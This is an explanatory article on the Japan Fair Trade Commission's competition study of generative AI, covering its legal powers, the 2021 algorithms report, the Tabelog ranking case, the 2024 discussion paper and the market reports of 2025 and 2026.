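# The Japan Fair Trade Commission and its study of competition in generative AI

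## The Commission, its law and its work on algorithms before 2024

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC, 公正取引委員会) is Japan's competition authority. It enforces the Antimonopoly Act, the country's general competition statute, against cartels, monopolies and a long list of unfair dealings between businesses. Since October 2024 it has been studying generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, computer code and other content on request. The study has so far produced a discussion paper, which divided the sector into three layers and raised five concerns, and two market reports, version 1.0 in June 2025 and version 2.0 in April 2026. When the study began, the Commission already had an established body of law to apply and an earlier inquiry into algorithms, finished in March 2021, to build on.

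### The Commission and its powers

A chair and four commissioners head the Commission. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of parliament, and they exercise their powers independently. Eiji Chatani became chair in May 2025, when Kazuyuki Furuya retired after nearly five years in the post. Chatani's term runs to March 2028 and he could serve another, according to the lawyer Goki Niimura in a 2025 newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

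The market study is the Commission's mildest tool. The Commission gathers facts and publishes a report without accusing any company, but it can also act on what it finds. In 2020 it surveyed all 57,524 member stores of Japan's major convenience store chains, sent each headquarters the answers from its own stores with a request for improvements, and afterwards revised its guidelines on franchising. The Commission describes this in the OECD's *Annual Report on Competition Policy Developments in Japan* (2021).

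When the Commission suspects a violation, it opens an investigation. It can then issue a cease-and-desist order and, for some violations, impose a surcharge paid to the state. The company can instead offer a commitment plan, in which it promises to end the suspected conduct and sometimes to repay those it hurt. If the Commission approves the plan, it closes the case without finding that the company broke the law. In the year to March 2021, the Commission opened 101 investigations, took 15 of these legal measures and ordered four companies to pay surcharges totaling 4.32 billion yen. Companies returned another two billion yen to their suppliers and other trading partners that year, most of it from Amazon's Japanese arm under an approved commitment plan.

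In April 2024 the Commission accepted a commitment plan under which Google changed contract terms so that Yahoo Japan and others could offer competing services, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024 Japan* (2025). A year later, the Commission issued a cease-and-desist order against Google for requiring makers of Android phones to preinstall its search service and browser, and for sharing advertising revenue with manufacturers and carriers that favoured those products. The order required Google to stop and to appoint an independent monitor for five years. Niimura notes that the Commission imposed no fine.

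The Commission also reviews mergers and share purchases, and received 266 advance notifications in the year to March 2021. It can also examine deals below the notification thresholds if the price is high and the deal looks likely to affect consumers in Japan. The Commission also enforces the Mobile Software Competition Act (MSCA), which took full effect in December 2025 and sets rules in advance for the largest providers of smartphone software.

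### What the Antimonopoly Act forbids

Two of the Act's prohibitions matter most for generative AI. The first is private monopolization. According to the Commission's note for the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a business commits it when, alone or with others and by any means, it excludes or controls the business activities of other enterprises and so causes, against the public interest, "a substantial restraint of competition" in some market. Being large is not itself an offence, and the prohibition also covers small markets. In 2020 the Commission penalised Mainami Aviation Services, a fuel supplier at Yao Airport, for getting its customers not to take fuel from its one named competitor.

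The second prohibition, on unfair trade practices, is wider and has a lower threshold. A tendency to impede fair competition is enough, whereas private monopolization requires a substantial restraint. The Act describes some unfair trade practices itself. For others, it sets out types and lets the Commission designate particular conduct that has this tendency. The prohibited practices include tie-in sales, unjustified discrimination in trade terms, contracts that unjustly forbid a customer to deal with competitors, and interference with a competitor's transactions, which means unjustly obstructing a deal between a competitor and its customer by blocking the contract, inducing a breach or in some other way.

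Abuse of superior bargaining position is an unfair trade practice with no close European counterpart. It occurs when a company exploits a trading partner that is too dependent on it to refuse. Jones Day's *Japanese Court Holds That a Customer-Review Algorithm Change Abused "Superior Bargaining Power"* (2022) distinguishes it from the European offence of abusing a dominant position. The company's strength is judged relative to that partner, so it can be in a superior position without dominating its market.

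The Commission's main test in its generative AI study is whether conduct has a market foreclosure effect. Atsushi Yamada and Yuri Shindo explain in *公正取引委員会が公表した「生成 AIに関する実態調査報告書 ver.2.0」について* (山田 and 新藤, 2026) that this effect exists where conduct is likely to exclude existing competitors or newcomers, or to reduce their opportunities to trade. The Commission therefore does not need to wait for a competitor to fail.

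Suppose a company uses its large archive of recorded Japanese telephone calls to make transcription software, and refuses to license the archive to a start-up that wants to build a competing product. If four other firms license equally good archives at about the same price, the start-up can use one of those with little delay. The refusal is then almost certainly lawful, because a business may ordinarily choose whom it deals with. But if the company holds nearly all such recordings and a new collection would take years to assemble, the refusal may keep the start-up and others like it out of transcription software, and it could be private monopolization or an unfair trade practice. Even then, the company might have a good reason to refuse, for instance that the callers never agreed to let outsiders hear the recordings.

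### Some technical terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training creates the model by processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests. Both require a great many calculations at once, for which developers mostly rely on the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip first designed for computer graphics. Developers can buy GPUs or rent them over the internet from a cloud service, a business that hires out computing and storage. An API (application programming interface) is a connection that lets one company's software use another's.

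### The 2021 report on algorithms

In July 2020 the Commission set up a Study Group on Competition Policy in Digital Markets, with specialists in competition law, information law, economics and data technology. The group met eight times and interviewed businesses, and the Commission published its report, *Algorithms/AI and Competition Policy*, on 31 March 2021. The report covered five themes: coordinated conduct through algorithms, ranking manipulation, personalization, algorithms as a source of competitive strength, and the problems of digital platforms.

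A cartel requires an agreement between competitors, but pricing software may align their prices without any communication between them. Japanese law does not require the agreement to be explicit. It is enough that each competitor recognises that the others are raising their prices and tacitly accepts it. *公正取引委員会 デジタル市場における競争政策に関する研究会 ｢アルゴリズム／AI と競争政策｣報告書の公表* (Tatsuya Tsunoda, 角田龍哉, 2021) sets out how the group applied this rule to pricing software. In the group's view, companies have an agreement if they understand how their algorithms work, each know that the others use algorithms that align prices, and keep using them while accepting that result.

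The group described pricing software that applies rules written by the seller, software that forecasts demand by machine learning, and software that uses reinforcement learning to try out prices and learn from the resulting sales or profit. Tsunoda points out that the legal analysis depends on how companies use the software rather than on these technical differences. The group analyzed four uses.

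A monitoring algorithm watches competitors' prices. Members of a cartel can use one to spot a cheat quickly and retaliate. They can also have pricing software apply the agreed prices automatically, which saves them the frequent meetings that cartels need when the market shifts. This is the easy case, since an agreement already exists and the software only carries it out.

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors get their pricing algorithm from the same third party, such as a software vendor, a trade association or the operator of an online mall. They may break the law without communicating with each other if they know that the algorithm will align their prices. Sellers may also break it if they keep using a platform knowing that it has announced it will cap every seller's discount at the same rate. Merely knowing that a competitor has bought the same product is unlikely to be enough for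 a violation. If a vendor that supplies most of the pricing software in a market aligned its customers' prices without telling them, the customers would have no agreement, but the vendor might be guilty of private monopolization for controlling their businesses.

Signalling algorithms announce a price rise and monitor the response, so that competitors can settle on a higher price before any of them risks losing customers. According to the group, the Commission may infer an agreement if the signal contains odd symbols or information of little value to customers, but competitors can read it and respond by raising their own prices.

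Finally, several companies might each install a self-learning algorithm to maximise profit, and the algorithms might all arrive at prices above the competitive level. The group thought this alone was not an unlawful agreement, so the Act's cartel rule would not cover it, even though customers could pay as much as they would under a cartel. The group did suggest that companies design such software so that they can stop it. Amato (2021), in *Algorithms and AI Under Scrutiny by the Japan Fair Trade Commission*, adds that the group thought it was still unclear how these programs coordinate prices and wanted the Commission to keep watch.

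The group worried about rankings on influential search engines, online malls and comparison sites that list their own products beside those of competitors. Such a provider could adjust its algorithm to put its own products first. This practice, known as self-preferencing, may count as private monopolization or as interference with a competitor's transactions. A provider could also lower a seller's ranking without good reason, or threaten a lower ranking to enforce exclusive contracts or get better terms. Proving any of this requires examining the algorithm, so the group wanted the Commission to train staff and bring in outside experts. Some of Japan's trade agreements restrict demands for source code but make an exception for regulators' orders to disclose an algorithm, so Tsunoda thought the legal standing of a voluntary request was uncertain.

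The group took a milder view of personalization, the tailoring of offers and prices to individual customers. Personalization often increases competition, so the group opposed a blanket restriction, but it saw a danger that a powerful company could identify the customers a newcomer is trying to win and cut prices only for them. The group left for further discussion whether the Act should also deal with companies that charge vulnerable consumers more, and the Commission still listed this as a question for further discussion in its 2026 OECD note.

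The group then examined data as a source of competitive strength. A service with many users collects more data, which improves its algorithm and attracts more users, who supply more data. The group recognised that this loop can bring real improvements but can also keep newcomers out and give the leading company a motive to stop rivals from starting their own. Large digital platforms raised all these concerns, and the group recommended that they open their APIs and let users take their data elsewhere.

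### The Tabelog case

While the study group was meeting, a dispute over a ranking algorithm was already before the Tokyo District Court. Tabelog, a restaurant review site that Kakaku.com runs, scores restaurants out of five and gives some reviewers more weight than others. On 21 May 2019 Kakaku.com changed the formula without notifying the restaurants affected. Part of the change applied to chain restaurants, except family restaurants and fast food. Hanryumura, which runs the Korean barbecue chain KollaBo, sued after the scores of 21 of its restaurants fell. It sought about 639 million yen and an order against the formula, alleging discriminatory treatment and abuse of superior bargaining position.

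Kakaku.com argued that scores are a service to diners and so not part of its dealings with restaurants. In an opinion that the District Court requested in September 2021, the Commission accepted that the scores could count as part of a transaction, according to Shigemura and Motojima (重村 and 元島, 2024), in *食べログ事件・高裁判決*. In June 2022 the court found an abuse, reasoning that restaurants relied on the site too heavily to refuse unfavourable terms, as Jiji Press reported in *食べログ評価下げ「優越地位乱用」 独禁法違反、3840万円賠償命令* (2022). It awarded 38.4 million yen, or 1.6 million a month for two years, but refused to ban the formula.

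Both sides appealed, and on 19 January 2024 the Tokyo High Court dismissed all of the chain's claims. Kakaku.com had by then disclosed another part of the 2019 change, a new scoring method that it had withheld at the first trial. The chain called this an afterthought, but the judges believed Kakaku.com and assessed the 2019 change as a whole rather than the treatment of chains alone. According to Particle.news' *Japan's Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform's Win*, the Supreme Court later dismissed the chain's appeal, which made final the High Court's view that the change was reasonable.

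The study group's main worry about rankings was that a platform might favour its own products. The result does not settle this, since Kakaku.com does not compete with the restaurants it scores. But it supports the group's concern about proof, because the claimant went through an entire trial without knowing the full formula, and the passages describing it are blacked out in the published judgment.

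### Generative AI after the 2021 report

The study group finished about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had examined algorithms that priced, sorted and matched things other people made, whereas a foundation model produces content itself. Developers sell access to the model, so it has its own competitors and suppliers. The group had considered data mainly as something a platform gathers from its users, but developers of foundation models also need vast amounts of material from elsewhere, along with scarce engineers and thousands of GPUs.

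The study group's report came closest to the issues raised by generative AI in a passage on AI platforms that combine chips with development software and reach customers through the cloud. The group warned that a company strong in one of these layers might use that strength to strengthen its position in another. Its examples were image and speech recognition. None of the report's five themes covered a cloud company that invests in a model developer and also sells it computing power, or a phone with a built-in model. The report's analysis of rankings also assumed a list whose order an investigator can see, whereas a chatbot may name only one product.

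## The October 2024 discussion paper and the responses to it

On 17 July 2024 Tetsuya Fujimoto, the Commission's secretary general, told a press conference that the agency was considering a study of generative AI. A few large technology companies held much of the chips, data and skilled staff that developers need, and he saw a risk that they would restrict supply to others. He was also concerned that they would favour their own services and lock in customers, according to Jiji Press's *生成AIの実態調査検討* (2024).

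The Japan Fair Trade Commission's market studies often take more than a year. It judged that generative AI was changing too fast for that, so it decided to publish quickly and revise as it learned more. On 2 October 2024 it issued a discussion paper, "Generative AI and Competition", with questions for the public, and took replies until 22 November. Sakamaki (2024) reported the new approach on the day of the launch in *Generative AI survey in Japan to uncover competition concerns, public input welcome*. The Commission received 712 replies from businesses in Japan and abroad, trade associations, sole traders and consumers, according to its *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書ver.1.0* (2025). It also interviewed about 50 companies, experts, ministries and others.

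A few days after the consultation closed, a Commission official said that the first report might raise concerns about some areas or simply assess the market (Sakamaki, 2024, *Generative AI survey in Japan conducted with open stance for outcome*).

### The three layers in 2024

The Commission divided the sector into infrastructure, model and application layers. The infrastructure layer consists of computing resources, data and skilled staff. Developers in the model layer use these to make models that generate text, images or sound, and companies in the application layer build products on those models for customers in fields such as finance, construction, medicine and law.

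The Commission wrote that one manufacturer held about 80% of the global GPU market. It repeated the figure in its note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), again without naming the company, which is Nvidia. The footnote leads to *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* (Carugati, 2023), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Carugati gives Nvidia 82% for 2022 and Intel and AMD 9% each, using numbers from a website for stock-market investors. Those numbers cover discrete GPUs, which are separate from a computer's main processor. This category includes graphics cards for video games and excludes Google's own AI chips, for which Carugati has no figure, so Nvidia's share of the chips developers used to train models could have been higher or lower than 80%.

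The Commission's explanation of why customers stayed with Nvidia was better evidence of the company's strength. Nvidia's chips were fast, and its software made it easier to write programs that run many calculations at once. Other companies were developing alternatives, but they remained far behind, and some experts thought the gap extremely hard to close. Demand for GPUs exceeded supply worldwide, and even Big Tech companies, the largest digital platforms, had to compete for them. Japanese chip designers hoped to win customers on power consumption and price.

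Data was a problem more specific to Japan. Fewer people use Japanese online than English, so developers have less Japanese text to train on. Japanese companies were also cautious about collecting it, for fear of copyright claims. Data owners had already sued developers abroad, and some websites forbid automated copying in their terms of use. The Commission also saw an opportunity, since domestic companies might be able to make better specialised models for Japanese than Big Tech.

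The discussion paper gave a more pessimistic account of staffing. Few people can design GPUs or build generative AI models, and Big Tech could pay them the most. Japanese companies found them very hard to hire, and some respondents to the Commission's early inquiries saw this as a bottleneck for the whole field.

In the model layer, by contrast, the Commission found vigorous competition, because Big Tech and other leading developers kept updating their large language models, which generate text. According to Li Yuheng (李昱恆, 2025), in *競爭法於生成式AI產業的適用*, global companies were ahead in general-purpose models, while Japanese companies sold products with functions customised to a client's needs. Open models helped the Japanese companies do this. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can run and adapt it. The developer of a closed model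 keeps it private and usually sells access through an API. The Commission thought that open models made entry cheaper, especially for start-ups, and asked how competition policy should treat open and closed models.

### Dependence across the layers

Only a few companies, mostly Big Tech and the leading start-ups, had their own computing resources. Most developers rented them from a cloud service. The largest cloud companies also developed models, so a developer could depend on a competitor for computing power.

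The Commission thought the whole sector was prone to lock-in because switching suppliers is expensive in every layer. A developer that has written its software for one company's chips must rebuild much of it to use another's. Moving to a different cloud service, or to its own machines, brings further costs, and a customer that has adapted a model to its needs may be unable to take the adapted parts elsewhere. Lock-in does not require misconduct, since a chip with excellent software will attract developers who then find it hard to leave, even if its maker does nothing to stop them.

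Partnerships were another link. A large company might invest in a start-up and supply it with computing power, and the start-up might license its model in return. The start-up gets resources it could not otherwise afford. The large company can add the model to its search engine, office software or cloud service, which the Commission worried would strengthen its position in markets it already led.

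### The five concerns

The Commission described five kinds of conduct that might harm competition but did not allege that any company was engaging in them. *生成AIに関する独占禁止法上の論点* (Tani 谷京, 2025), an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, presents Tani's own matching of each kind with provisions of the Antimonopoly Act and earlier cases.

**Access restrictions and exclusion of competitors.** A leading chipmaker might sell GPUs to a model developer only if the developer agrees not to buy from anyone else, which would deprive other chipmakers of revenue they need to design their next chips. A model developer that gathers data through a popular online service might deny that data to competitors. Either practice could be private monopolization, or an unfair trade practice if the effect on competition is weaker. In 2005 the Commission acted against Intel, whose processors dominated Japanese-made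 personal computers, for offering five computer makers rebates that increased with the share of their processors they bought from Intel. Exclusionary private monopolization can lead to surcharges and criminal penalties. Unfair trade practices carry no criminal penalties, but a victim can ask a court to stop them even if the Commission has not taken up the case.

The Commission would have to show that the supplier had a strong market position, that its terms or refusals kept business from others, and that those others had no adequate alternative. A GPU shortage would complicate the case, because a customer that receives none may have been refused supply or may just be waiting its turn like every other buyer.

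People increasingly ask chatbots what to buy. If the developer of a leading model designs it to favour the developer's own products, a practice known as self-preferencing, sellers of competing products may lose customers without knowing why. Tani compares this with search rankings, where the European Commission fined Google for placing its own shopping comparison service above others. The JFTC's 2021 study group had treated such self-preferencing as possible private monopolization or interference with a competitor's transactions.

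Favoritism would be harder to prove in a model's answers than in a ranking, because the answers change with the wording of a question and a model might recommend its developer's product simply because many web pages praise it. Investigators would need to compare many answers and find evidence that the developer had caused the favoritism, for example in its training instructions or in the material it selected. They would also have to show that the answers affected sales enough to harm competition.

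A company with a strong cloud service might require customers to use its own generative AI model as well. Customers who would have chosen another model would then have less reason to pay for it, and its developer may struggle to find enough buyers. This could be an unlawful tie-in sale or, if the effect is severe enough, private monopolization. In a 1998 precedent, the Commission took action against Microsoft for supplying Excel, the leading spreadsheet, together with Word, whose share grew after trailing that of a competing word processor.

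Much of a tying case could depend on whether an email program and a button for drafting replies are two separate products, which is less obvious than it was for Excel and Word. The Commission would also have to show that customers had no real choice and that the tie foreclosed the market to other model developers. Lack of choice would be harder to show if customers could switch the model off and connect another through an API than if they had to pay for it regardless.

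If competing hotels all ask the same AI product what to charge, it may recommend similar prices to each of them because it draws on the same data and processes them in the same way. The Commission's concern about such parallel conduct extended its 2021 work on shared pricing software to generative AI. The same obstacle remains, because the Commission would need evidence that the hotels knew the product would align their prices and accepted this. The Commission also acknowledged that AI could make price comparison easier and so increase price competition.

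Tani cites cases from 1982 and 2007 in which suppliers fought a price war that squeezed out a third business, and the Commission found that each supplier had engaged in an unfair trade practice. The cases show that separate acts can together harm competition. But they concerned prices that were too low, so they are not much help against software that keeps prices high.

**Acquiring specialised talent through partnerships.** Competition for engineers is normally good for them and for the market, and the Commission did not object to it. Its concern was partnerships that aim to keep skilled people from competitors and have much the same effect as transferring the business. Article 16 of the Act forbids a company from taking over all or an important part of another company's business if this would substantially restrain competition. Tani suggests that hiring a whole team or department from a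 competitor could fall under this rule.

Mergers that involve small market shares, or barely change them, ordinarily fall within a safe harbour and avoid detailed review. Most acquisitions of AI start-ups would qualify because the start-ups have few sales. But since 2019, the Commission's merger guidelines have allowed it to review such mergers in detail when a company's data or intellectual property gives it competitive potential that its sales do not reflect. Tani thinks the Commission might extend this exception to a start-up whose main asset is its staff.

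### When a licence and a hiring round amount to a business transfer

Suppose a start-up with 50 employees has trained a model that drafts medical records in Japanese. A large cloud company pays six billion yen to license the model and, in the same month, hires 42 of the employees, including everyone who trained the model and most of those who dealt with hospitals. The cloud company buys no shares. The start-up keeps its name and the model, which it can license to anyone else.

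The cloud company has formally obtained a licence and some new employees. The remaining eight people cannot update the model, and a hospital is unlikely to renew a contract for software that nobody can maintain. If the hospitals follow the engineers to the cloud company within a few months, it will have the technology, the people who understand it and the customers. Buying the business outright would have given it little more, so there would be a strong case for treating the deal as a transfer.

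The case would be much weaker if 12 engineers had left and the start-up had kept releasing new versions and gaining hospital customers. It would also be weaker if the 42 had resigned over two years to join different employers. It would be stronger if the licence barred the start-up from licensing the model to others, because the start-up could then no longer compete even as a supplier of the old version.

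The Commission would still have to show that the deal substantially restrained competition. If six other companies sell good software for medical records, losing the start-up probably changes little. If the cloud company already sells the leading product and the start-up was its only serious challenger, hospitals may face higher prices or slower improvement. The cloud company might reply that the start-up was about to run out of money. The Commission would then have to determine whether the start-up could have survived, found another buyer, or lost the same engineers anyway.

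The discussion paper contained no test for how many people, or which ones, make up an important part of a business. It also did not cover freelance engineers, whom a developer might bind with long non-compete clauses. Tani notes that such terms could be an abuse of superior bargaining position if they go beyond what the developer reasonably needs, for example by restricting a badly paid freelancer for years.

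### Objections from industry and researchers

Several organisations told the Commission that these markets were more open than it feared. The legal and intellectual property committee of the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA, 2024) replied that hardware companies, start-ups and cloud providers all supplied chips other than Nvidia's GPUs, and that developers could rent affordable computing power from small providers as well as large ones. The committee did not cite evidence for this or say which of JEITA's members the claims came from.

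The Commission had already recognised that other chips existed, but said that they lagged well behind Nvidia's and that developers would have to rebuild their software to use them. JEITA did not address the cost of switching, so its list of alternative suppliers does not settle whether developers could realistically switch. The list matters a good deal to a new developer choosing its first chips, but it may matter much less to one with years of work invested in Nvidia's software.

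JEITA also said that many developers train on high-quality open datasets. This is a fair answer to general concerns about data, but JEITA did not say how much of that data was in Japanese, and the Commission had described a shortage of Japanese data.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit US research centre that applies economics to competition law, made a broader case against intervention. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *ICLE Comments on Generative AI and Competition*, doubted that large platforms could use their data to dominate generative AI. Google and Meta had enormous amounts of data and years of experience, yet OpenAI had the first major success. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's Bard. In image generation, Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion were also ahead of the platforms' own products.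 ICLE also cited research finding that extra data becomes less useful after a certain point.

These figures are good evidence that owning the most data does not guarantee success, but they do little to show that a start-up can manage without a large platform. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as Carugati records, and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, before adding another $10 billion in 2023. ChatGPT's rise fits the Commission's account of partnerships at least as well as it fits ICLE's account of data.

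ICLE's argument about market definition was stronger. A competition authority must decide which products compete with one another before it decides that a company has market power. Manne and colleagues argued that "AI" covers many different products, some of which compete with products that do not use AI. A business may regard a chatbot and a call centre as substitutes, for example. If the authority counts only chatbots, it will overestimate the chatbot company's power and may block something useful.

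The Commission did not make this mistake, because its three layers described the sector and it did not define any market for a case. But others could easily use the layers as a shortcut to defining markets. Li, writing for lawyers in Taiwan, suggests that the authority there might start from the layers and then consider separate markets for applications built on open, closed and in-house models. Customers may not care which kind of model a product uses, in which case all three kinds of application would belong in one market. The 80% figure could mislead in the same way, because it measures a category of hardware that includes products no AI developer would buy.

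JEITA argued that Big Tech cannot hold on to all skilled people, citing Mistral, founded in April 2023, and Sakana AI, founded in Japan three months later, both by people who had worked for established model developers. These examples support that claim but are less relevant to the Commission's fifth concern, which was about large companies taking a start-up's people back through a partnership. ICLE treated this "cornering" of talent as a question of merger policy and warned that if authorities threaten to intervene whenever a large company works with a start-up, they may discourage an important source of competition. The Commission's wording was narrower, covering only partnerships that aim to lock up skilled people and have substantially the effect of a business transfer, although without a clearer test a cautious company might avoid harmless deals as well.

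The AI Alliance (2024) wanted the Commission to support open models. IBM and Meta, which both release open models, launched the Alliance in 2023 as a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit organisations to promote open AI. The Alliance argued that open models spare small companies the cost of training their own, put pressure on the prices of closed models, and let banks or hospitals keep sensitive data on their own machines. It could quote the discussion paper, in which the Commission had already written that open models lower barriers to entry.

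Running a free model still requires chips, and a company without them must go back to the cloud. The company also needs a suitable licence. Carugati describes Koala, a model that researchers made by adapting Meta's LLaMA for less than $100. At the time Meta allowed only non-commercial use of LLaMA, so a start-up could not have sold the result. LLaMA would also not have met the AI Alliance's own definition of an open model, which requires permission for commercial use. Developers can also stop releasing new versions. One article that the Alliance cites in its favour describes the open-source boom as "built on Big Tech's handouts" and raises the question of how long it will last.

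The App Association (2024), which says it represents small app developers, warned that government intervention in mobile ecosystems would damage a cheap and secure way for them to reach customers. This was mainly an objection to smartphone rules, which the discussion paper did not propose. However, some participants in the Commission's interviews after the paper's release shared the concerns it raised, especially about access restrictions and tying.

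## The market study reports of June 2025 and April 2026

The Commission published version 1.0 of its report on 6 June 2025. It put a version number in the title because it did not regard the report as final, and it opened a form on its website for further information. The report is based on the 712 submissions and about 50 interviews that followed the discussion paper.

A later update to Werner's *Japan Fair Trade Commission Seeks Input on Generative AI Competition Concerns* (2024) mentions an interim report of March 2025, but the Commission's own account includes no such document. Werner may have misdated version 1.0, which Clifford Chance's *JFTC publishes interim report on generative AI* (2025) also calls an interim report.

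The Commission put the Japanese market for generative AI at 118.8 billion yen in 2023 and expected it to reach about 1.78 trillion yen in 2030, growing 47.2% a year. Both market figures come from a 2023 survey by the trade association JEITA. A seven-year forecast for such a young market is little more than a guess, though it supports the Commission's view that the market was at an early stage.

### What had changed since 2024

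Developers could now get Nvidia's GPUs more easily because supply had increased. The Commission still put Nvidia's share of the global GPU market at about 80%. If that figure rests on the same 2022 data as the one in the discussion paper, it cannot show whether that share had changed. With the worst of the shortage over, it is easier to bring a case against a chipmaker that leaves a customer without GPUs, because the chipmaker can less easily blame short supply.

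The Commission also began to distinguish chips for training from chips for inference. Nvidia's GPUs remained standard for training. Inference generally needs less computing capacity, so speed and low power consumption matter more. Big Tech companies, established chipmakers and start-ups were all offering alternatives for inference, so competition was stronger there, as the Commission explained in its note for the OECD. A single market share for all GPUs would not show that a chipmaker was much stronger in training than in inference.

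Opinions on switching between cloud services had become more mixed. Some chips are available only through one cloud service, so a developer that leaves the service must also change its chips. Some respondents said that switching was easy, and some providers were competing by offering to simplify it. The three largest cloud companies still had a high combined share of GPU rental in Japan.

Some respondents thought Big Tech had an advantage in data, while others thought the advantage was small or non-existent. Developers had already used much of the good material on the open web and were turning to synthetic data, which computer programs generate to resemble real data. The Commission accepted that a model needs a certain amount of Japanese text to work well in Japanese, so the 2024 concern about Japanese data remains plausible. But it could not say how much text a model needs, or how far owning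 such text would strengthen a developer's market position.

The staffing situation was somewhat better. Engineers were leaving Big Tech to found companies or join start-ups, and Japanese companies, although they paid less, found it easier to train and hire local people. In the model layer, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the American stock market. The Commission thought that more efficient techniques could change the structure of competition. These include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and mixture of experts, in which only part of a model processes each request.

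Partnerships between Big Tech and start-ups were common. Respondents thought these partnerships could strengthen or weaken competition, and the Commission did not take a side.

### What nobody reported

No respondent described a specific act restricting access to chips. One foreign chipmaker said it had no reason to restrict access, because it would be finished if it supplied only a few companies and they stopped buying. That is a sensible reason to sell widely, but it is less reassuring about the exclusive contracts that worried the Commission in 2024, because a chipmaker can sell to everyone and still ask each customer not to buy elsewhere.

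No one reported the kinds of self-preferencing, parallel conduct or talent acquisition through partnerships that the discussion paper had described. MLex's *Future competition issues raised in Japan's first generative AI survey* summed up the outcome as concern about the future rather than evidence of present restrictions.

A lack of complaints is stronger evidence that a practice is not occurring when those affected would notice it and have a reason to complain. A developer knows when a supplier refuses to sell it chips, so the lack of complaints about such refusals is fairly good evidence, even allowing for customers who are afraid to offend a supplier. A shop that loses sales because a chatbot favours another company's products may never find out. Hotels whose software keeps their prices high have no reason to complain, and neither do the two parties to a hiring deal.

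The comments that raised competition concerns were mostly about access to phone software and the building of AI into established digital services.

### The dispute over phones

An on-device model is a generative AI model that runs on the phone rather than on a remote server. A foreign company told the Commission that such a model needs access to particular software on the phone's operating system. Developers without that access would each have to build their own workaround at great cost, and phone makers and users would lose any meaningful choice of model.

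A foreign model developer replied that it offered such software only to support its own on-device model, and only on devices meant to carry that model. It said the software was not part of the operating system and that other companies' models could run without it, using general development tools. It added that phone makers and app developers had already released such models.

The Japan Fair Trade Commission named neither company. The two companies' statements conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about the cost of doing without the software and the other is about whether it is possible. The software is not indispensable, since rival models are on the market, but their presence doesn't show whether they run as fast, use as little battery power or cost the same to develop. Such differences could be decisive under the Antimonopoly Act, because a company can foreclose a market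 by raising its rivals' costs even if they can still do business.

### The dispute over built-in AI

Another foreign model developer made the complaint about digital services. It said that a competitor, "Company A", was selling its AI as part of a product that already dominated among business customers, which would give Company A a large advantage in distribution. A Japanese developer that planned to enter the market had a similar worry. It said that customers who use the built-in AI have already connected it to their applications and security arrangements, so they are reluctant to adopt a newcomer's AI.

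A company that had built AI into its own online software answered that this was not tying, because the AI was an improvement to the software and not a separate product. It said that every major software company was doing the same and that customers wanted it. Another Japanese developer took a position in between. It thought companies would naturally put their own AI in their own services, because supporting other companies' AI costs money, and that the important question was whether users had an alternative within those services.

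The Commission accepts that combining functions is a normal way to innovate and is not in itself a problem. Whether a particular combination breaks the law depends on whether the AI is a separate product, whether the company has a strong position in the original service, and whether the combination forecloses the market.

For example, the maker of an accounting program that 70% of Japan's medium-sized companies use might add an assistant that answers tax questions and drafts reports, and raise the monthly price from 2,000 to 2,500 yen per user. Customers could not decline the assistant and keep the old price.

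The maker will struggle to argue that its tax assistant is a feature rather than a separate product if other companies sell tax assistants on their own and it sold its own as an optional extra last year. It could more easily call a function that files each receipt under the right heading a feature, because nobody would buy that without the accounting program. The maker can also argue that every software company now builds in AI. That argument helps if customers no longer think of assistants as something to buy separately, but it helps less if the other companies were only following the market leader.

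The **strong position** requirement concerns the accounting program, not the assistant. A 70% share is good initial evidence for the Commission, and its case is stronger if moving years of accounts to another program takes months. The existence of a dozen excellent AI developers, which the maker may cite in its defence, does not make it any easier for a customer to leave the accounting program.

**Foreclosure.** A customer already paying 500 yen for the built-in assistant may not want to pay another 1,000 yen for one from a rival AI developer. The rival may still do well if it can connect to the customer's accounts and also sells to companies that use other programs. But if the maker of the customer's program blocks the connection, the rival loses most medium-sized companies in the country. The Commission would also have to consider whether customers preferred the built-in assistant because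 it was better.

Version 1.0 did not apply this analysis to Company A or any other company.

### Version 2.0

The Commission published version 2.0 on 16 April 2026, after about 30 more interviews and further comments through its website. The report combined the discussion paper and version 1.0, according to a June 2026 newsletter by the lawyers Yamada and Shindo.

The Commission now counted AI cloud services as a type of computing resource, alongside chips. In version 1.0 it had discussed cloud services mainly as a source of switching costs. The classification describes a supply chain, with makers of chips and the software that runs them at the top, and data centres and cloud companies further down. The Commission expected Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud to keep their strong position in Japan.

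The JFTC also added AI agents to the application layer, meaning systems that perceive their environment and make decisions on their own to achieve a particular goal. In 2025 it wrote that agents could take over some or all of a routine workflow. By 2026 they were becoming established in everyday work and services. Version 2.0 also gives an overview of autonomous driving, but none of the conduct it warns about is specific to cars.

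The main legal change was to replace broad headings with particular acts. "Access restrictions" became restrictions on dedicated phone software, and "tying" became the integration of AI into existing digital services. Yamada and Shindo set out six types of conduct, each of which could also be private monopolization if it forecloses a market.

| Conduct by a company with a strong position | Competition at risk | Possible unfair trade practice | Concerns raised in interviews? |
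|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping rival app developers out of dedicated AI software that its own apps can use | Apps using the phone's built-in model | Interference with a competitor's transactions | Yes |
| Making the dedicated software work only with the built-in model | Apps using on-device models | Interference with a competitor's transactions | Yes |
| Building its AI into an established digital service | AI models and applications | Tie-in sales | Yes |
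| Blocking rival AI from that service | AI models | Interference with a competitor's transactions | Yes |
| Building its AI into its own cloud service | Generative AI, with no layer specified | Tie-in sales | No |
| Charging excessive AI licence fees only to users of rival clouds | Cloud services | Discriminatory prices or terms, or interference | No |

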